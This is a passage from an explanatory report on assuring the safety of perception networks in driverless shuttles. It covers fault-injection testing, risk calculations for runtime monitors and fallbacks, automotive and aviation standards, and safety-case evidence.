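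| Synergistic | A worn lidar scanner operates in fog | 9 | None specific to this category |

The toolkit inserts faults in bursts (unbroken runs of faulty frames) at four levels of severity. Gradual faults such as laser ageing can grow from mild to extreme. A log records the fault, its severity and the affected part of the sensor for every frame, so engineers can measure the delay before an alarm and repeat the test after a repair.

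Some routines use simple physics. The lidar's fog routine multiplies the strength of a reflection from distance r by e^(−2σr), where σ = 3.912/V and V is the visibility. At 50 m visibility, a reflection from a person 20 m away keeps about 4% of its strength. Possenti and colleagues use the formula to set the severity of the fog, not to predict how far a real lidar can detect people.

Software faults damage the data before fusion begins. The toolkit can delay camera and lidar frames by up to 0.8 s and radar frames by up to 2 s, during which the shuttle travels 8 m or 20 m at 10 m/s. A delayed image is as sharp as a current one, so a fusion network that weights sensors by the quality of their data has no basis for giving it less weight. When a sensor's driver software crashes, the toolkit repeats the last image for a camera but outputs an empty point cloud for a lidar, and a system that interprets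 this as an empty road will keep driving.

Combinations of weather and wear need their own tests. Suppose engineers have shown that the shuttle is safe with up to 30% of its lidar points missing. A worn scanner that loses 20% is within this limit, and so is fog that removes 25%, but together they remove 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 40%. The pattern of missing points can also resemble an ordinary cluttered scene, so a detector designed for single faults may not notice it. Possenti and colleagues constructed these combinations from single faults, so nobody knows yet how common they are on the road.

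The toolkit's severity levels have also not been calibrated against real damaged sensors, and its radar data contain no speeds, so it cannot test speed measurement, which is what radar does best. Possenti and colleagues therefore recommend treating the results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures. The share of real faults that a monitor detects also depends on how often each type occurs. A monitor that detects 93 of the 94 types still misses 10% of real faults if the remaining type accounts for that 10%.

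Corrupting sensor data also does not reproduce the mistakes a network makes on good data. Engineers can test how the system responds to those mistakes by deleting a pedestrian from the network's output or moving one by 3 m, much as Buerkle and colleagues did when they tested their checks.

### Calculating the risk of the whole chain

Suppose the shuttle's network makes dangerous errors at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, where a dangerous error is one that causes an accident unless the vehicle reacts. The monitor catches 99% of them, and the fallback succeeds in 98% of the cases caught. An accident happens if the monitor misses the error, or if it catches the error and the fallback fails:

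10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

False alarms cause 0.05 stops per hour, and each stop has a 10⁻⁴ chance of leading to an accident. This adds 5 × 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, for a total of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, or one accident in about 29,000 hours.

| Change to the design | Accidents from errors, per hour | Total with false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Monitor catches 99.5% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
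| Monitor catches everything | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fallback succeeds in 99% of cases | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fallback always succeeds | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Halving the fallback's failures helps as much as making the monitor perfect, because the fallback causes about two thirds of the accidents from errors. If a stricter threshold raises the monitor's detection rate to 99.5% but doubles false alarms to 0.1 stops per hour, the extra stops cancel the benefit. False alarms alone cause accidents 500 times as often as critical misses occur in Mobileye's calculation, which uses a rate of one per 100 million hours.

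The result is only valid if the 99% and 98% apply to the errors that occur on the road. Suppose a tenth of the dangerous errors happen in dense fog, where the monitor catches 90% of them and the fallback works only half the time, because pulling over depends on the same lidar. In clear air, the monitor catches every error and the fallback succeeds in 98% of cases. The monitor's average is still 99%, but the accident rate from errors becomes

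10⁻⁴ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) + 9 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.02 ≈ 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is almost two and a half times the original estimate, and engineers who tested the fallback only in clear air would miss this. The same fog may also trigger more false alarms and make each stop more dangerous, because drivers behind the shuttle see it later.

The monitor itself can break without anyone noticing. If this happens once every 10,000 hours and technicians test the monitor every 200 hours, it is out of action for an average of 100 hours before they find the fault. That is 1% of the time, which roughly doubles the share of missed errors. Testing the monitor with a known fault before every ten-hour shift reduces the time it is out of action to 0.05%.

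### What the car standards require

Three standards cover different causes of the same accident. Scholz and colleagues, who described the motor controller without a rotor sensor, explain how the standards fit together. The table applies their explanation to the shuttle.

| Standard | What it covers | Example in the shuttle | What engineers have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware and conventional software | The lidar loses power | Safety mechanisms control the fault, and their development was rigorous enough for the risk |
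| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies | The camera network misses a person at night | They searched for the conditions that trigger such errors, and the remaining risk meets their acceptance criteria |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Problems specific to AI | The training data contain few people at night | The data, training, tests and runtime measures support the safety requirements |

ISO 26262 grades risks by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, where D is the strictest. For hardware, higher levels limit failure rates and specify how many faults the system must detect. For software, the standard prescribes methods such as static analysis and fault injection instead of a failure rate. Plausibility checks and the logic that switches between modes are usually conventional software, so ISO 26262 applies to them even when the network they protect falls under the other two standards.

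According to Scholz and colleagues, engineers have little guidance on combining the three. They propose a single development process in which engineers re-examine the safety assumptions after any update to the network. This is particularly important for a monitor, because retraining can change which errors the network makes, so the monitor's old detection rate may no longer apply.

These standards also leave gaps. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, April 2026) compares nine standards and laws and finds that only ISO 21448 and the American standard UL 4600 cover implausible outputs. Its method assesses five limitations of networks: poor generalisation, high computing demand, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness.

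They rate each limitation twice, once for safety and once for security. The safety rating depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still control it. The security rating depends on how much damage an attack would do and how feasible it is. A sticker that makes the network mistake a vehicle for empty road has a high impact and medium feasibility, so they rate the risk as high and recommend more robust training. They rate the risk of an attack with an object that makes no sense in the scene as medium and recommend a plausibility check.

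The rating for implausible outputs deserves some caution. Pavlitska and colleagues consider the attack hard to carry out because it is "detectable if monitored", but this relies on a check that nobody has yet shown to work. They also assume that a driver may be able to regain control, which is impossible in a driverless shuttle. They rate the safety impact as relatively low, but in the Tempe crash an implausible sequence of classes preceded a death. They acknowledge that all the ratings are their own judgment and cover only cameras. The method is most useful for finding risks to investigate, and a manufacturer would have to redo the ratings for its own vehicle.

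### Linking claims to evidence

Engineers collect their results in the safety case. A common way to draw one is Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram in which a claim at the top branches into smaller claims until each rests on a piece of evidence. The diagram also states the context and the assumptions. For the shuttle, one branch might look like this:

- **Claim:** On this route, the network's dangerous errors and unnecessary stops together cause fewer than one accident in 25,000 hours.
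- **Argument:** Engineers calculate the rate from the network's errors, the monitor's misses, the fallback's failures and the unnecessary stops.
- **Evidence:** Labelled drives give the error rate, injected errors test the monitor and the fallback, and road tests count the false alarms.
- **Assumption:** The monitor and the fallback work as well in fog as in the tests.

The example with dense fog contradicts this assumption. Writing it down gives an assessor the chance to ask for the missing fog tests.

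Evidence about how a component was built is harder to turn into a number than test results. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks et al., 2020) does this in two steps. Work such as formal verification first gives engineers some initial confidence, and tests or operation then increase it. Because nobody knows the full probability distribution of failure rates, the method, called conservative Bayesian inference, uses the least favourable distribution that agrees with the initial confidence.

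Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the shuttle's emergency braking software has no design flaw, and it then passes 10,000 tests. The worst case for the other 10% is a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. A much larger one would probably have shown up in the tests, and a much smaller one would do little harm. Software with this failure probability has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, so the probability that the next use fails is at most about

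(0.1 × 0.37 × 10⁻⁴)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶

The result depends on the initial 90%, which someone has to justify. It also assumes that the software and its environment stay the same, so a software update or a new route weakens it. Zhao and colleagues add that nobody has a general method for dividing a reliability target between two channels that may fail on the same difficult inputs.

### The approach in European aviation

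In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says that evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the AI. It distinguishes four levels of reliance, from automated analysis with no link to decisions (level 0) to operations with little or no human intervention (level 3). EASA applies the same idea to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

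Like the car standards, EASA expects evidence about data, robustness and monitoring in operation. It emphasizes the human role more than they do, and warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. The crashes in which Tesla's system warned the driver too late illustrate why.

EASA's requirements are not final. The agency published its first proposed rules in November 2025, and in June 2026 it extended its separate technical guidance to level 3. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposed rules, and that a second proposal would adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation.

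EASA's guidance sets objectives but does not specify the tools and processes for reaching them (*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, 2026). In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) found relatively little in the aviation literature on how the choice of architecture affects safety requirements. One example is whether a monitor allows weaker requirements for the network it checks.

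### How much credit a monitor deserves

Nobody can currently prove that a large perception network detects every pedestrian. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), formal tools can prove, for example, that small changes to a network's input do not change its output. But that output may still be wrong. Engineers therefore disagree about how far a monitor can make up for a network they cannot verify.

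Supporters of giving checkers generous credit argue that most of the safety proof can rest on a simple checker. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced controllers. It cites automatic systems that keep military aircraft from hitting the ground or each other. These systems contain no neural networks, but they show that a checker can protect an aircraft without anyone verifying the pilot.

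The mathematics can also favour such a checker. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) argues that a neural network is unlikely to reach "possible perfection", but that a monitor may still make it safe. Possible perfection means that engineers can state a probability that a component has no flaws at all. Suppose the network makes 10⁻³ dangerous errors per hour, and engineers are 99.9% confident that the checker and its braking have no flaw. Even if a flawed checker failed every time the network did, the accident rate would be at most

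10⁻³ × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶ per hour

This requires only that doubts about the checker are unrelated to the network's error rate, so the network and the checker need not make independent errors. Testing the network is also feasible, because about 3,000 hours without a dangerous error are enough to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻³ per hour.

Sceptics reply that a monitor can only check what it can observe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes it a condition of runtime assurance that the system exposes the relevant state to the monitor. If dense fog hides a person from every sensor, even a flawless checker will accept the road as empty. The proof for Bansal and colleagues' lidar checker, for example, does not cover fog, moving obstacles or a person lying far ahead.

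The network's error rate of 10⁻³ is also only an estimate for one version on one set of roads. If an update raises it to 10⁻², the accident rate rises tenfold even though the monitor has not changed. Some organisations reject opaque systems whatever safeguards are added. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the pilots' association ECA, which considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach decisions.

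*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) offers a middle position. Engineers first prove that the system is safe under explicit assumptions, then build a calibrated monitor for each assumption and combine the results. Suppose the shuttle's monitors give 99% confidence that the lidar's view is clear, 98% that the brakes have full force and 95% that nothing ahead is moving towards the shuttle. The doubts add up to 1 + 2 + 5 = 8%, so the proof applies with at least 92% confidence, regardless of how the assumptions depend on each other. This approach can cause unnecessary stops, because an assumption can be violated without an accident following.

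The most defensible policy is to grant safety credit for each hazard separately. A simple checker with its own sensor can receive a lot of credit for the obstacles and conditions its proof covers, and none for the rest. A statistical monitor should be credited only with the detection rate that engineers have measured on the network's own errors. The three monitors that Dario and colleagues tested on runway images removed about half of the hazard, which justifies claiming only a twofold reduction. The network still needs its own limit on dangerous errors, because the monitor or the fallback could fail on any of them.

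### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can turn these points into specific questions. Some of those below are adapted from questions that EASA suggests to authorities. Where an answer is missing, Zhao and colleagues recommend restricting the operation and relaxing the limits as evidence accumulates. For example, the shuttle could at first run at a lower speed and only in clear weather.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
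|---|---|
| Where may the vehicle operate, and where not? | Measured limits for weather, speed and roads, with tests just beyond them |
| What happens if the primary network misses a person completely? | Tests that delete people from its output, and a channel that detects them without it |
| How often do the channels fail together? | Joint misses over labelled encounters in each type of weather, with an upper confidence limit |
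| What could mislead the network and the monitor at once? | A list of shared sensors, data, clocks and power supplies, with a test for each |
| How many of the network's own errors does the monitor catch? | The detection rate for whole events and the false alarms per hour, both at the threshold used in the vehicle |
| How would anyone notice a broken monitor? | Self-tests with known faults, and the longest time between them |
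| Does the vehicle reach the right mode in time? | Detection, delay and final mode for each injected fault, including combinations |
| Does the fallback work in the conditions that trigger it? | Tests in the same fog, power cut or radio dead spot, with many vehicles needing help at once |
| How much harm do unnecessary stops cause? | Stops per hour and the accident risk of each, including for traffic behind |
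| Can the people involved do what the design expects? | Reaction times of people who have had nothing to do for an hour |
| When may a stopped vehicle move again? | Tests with a person lying beside or under it |
| Which changes make the evidence invalid? | A list of updates, routes and sensor changes that require new tests, and a search of recordings for problems that triggered no alarm |
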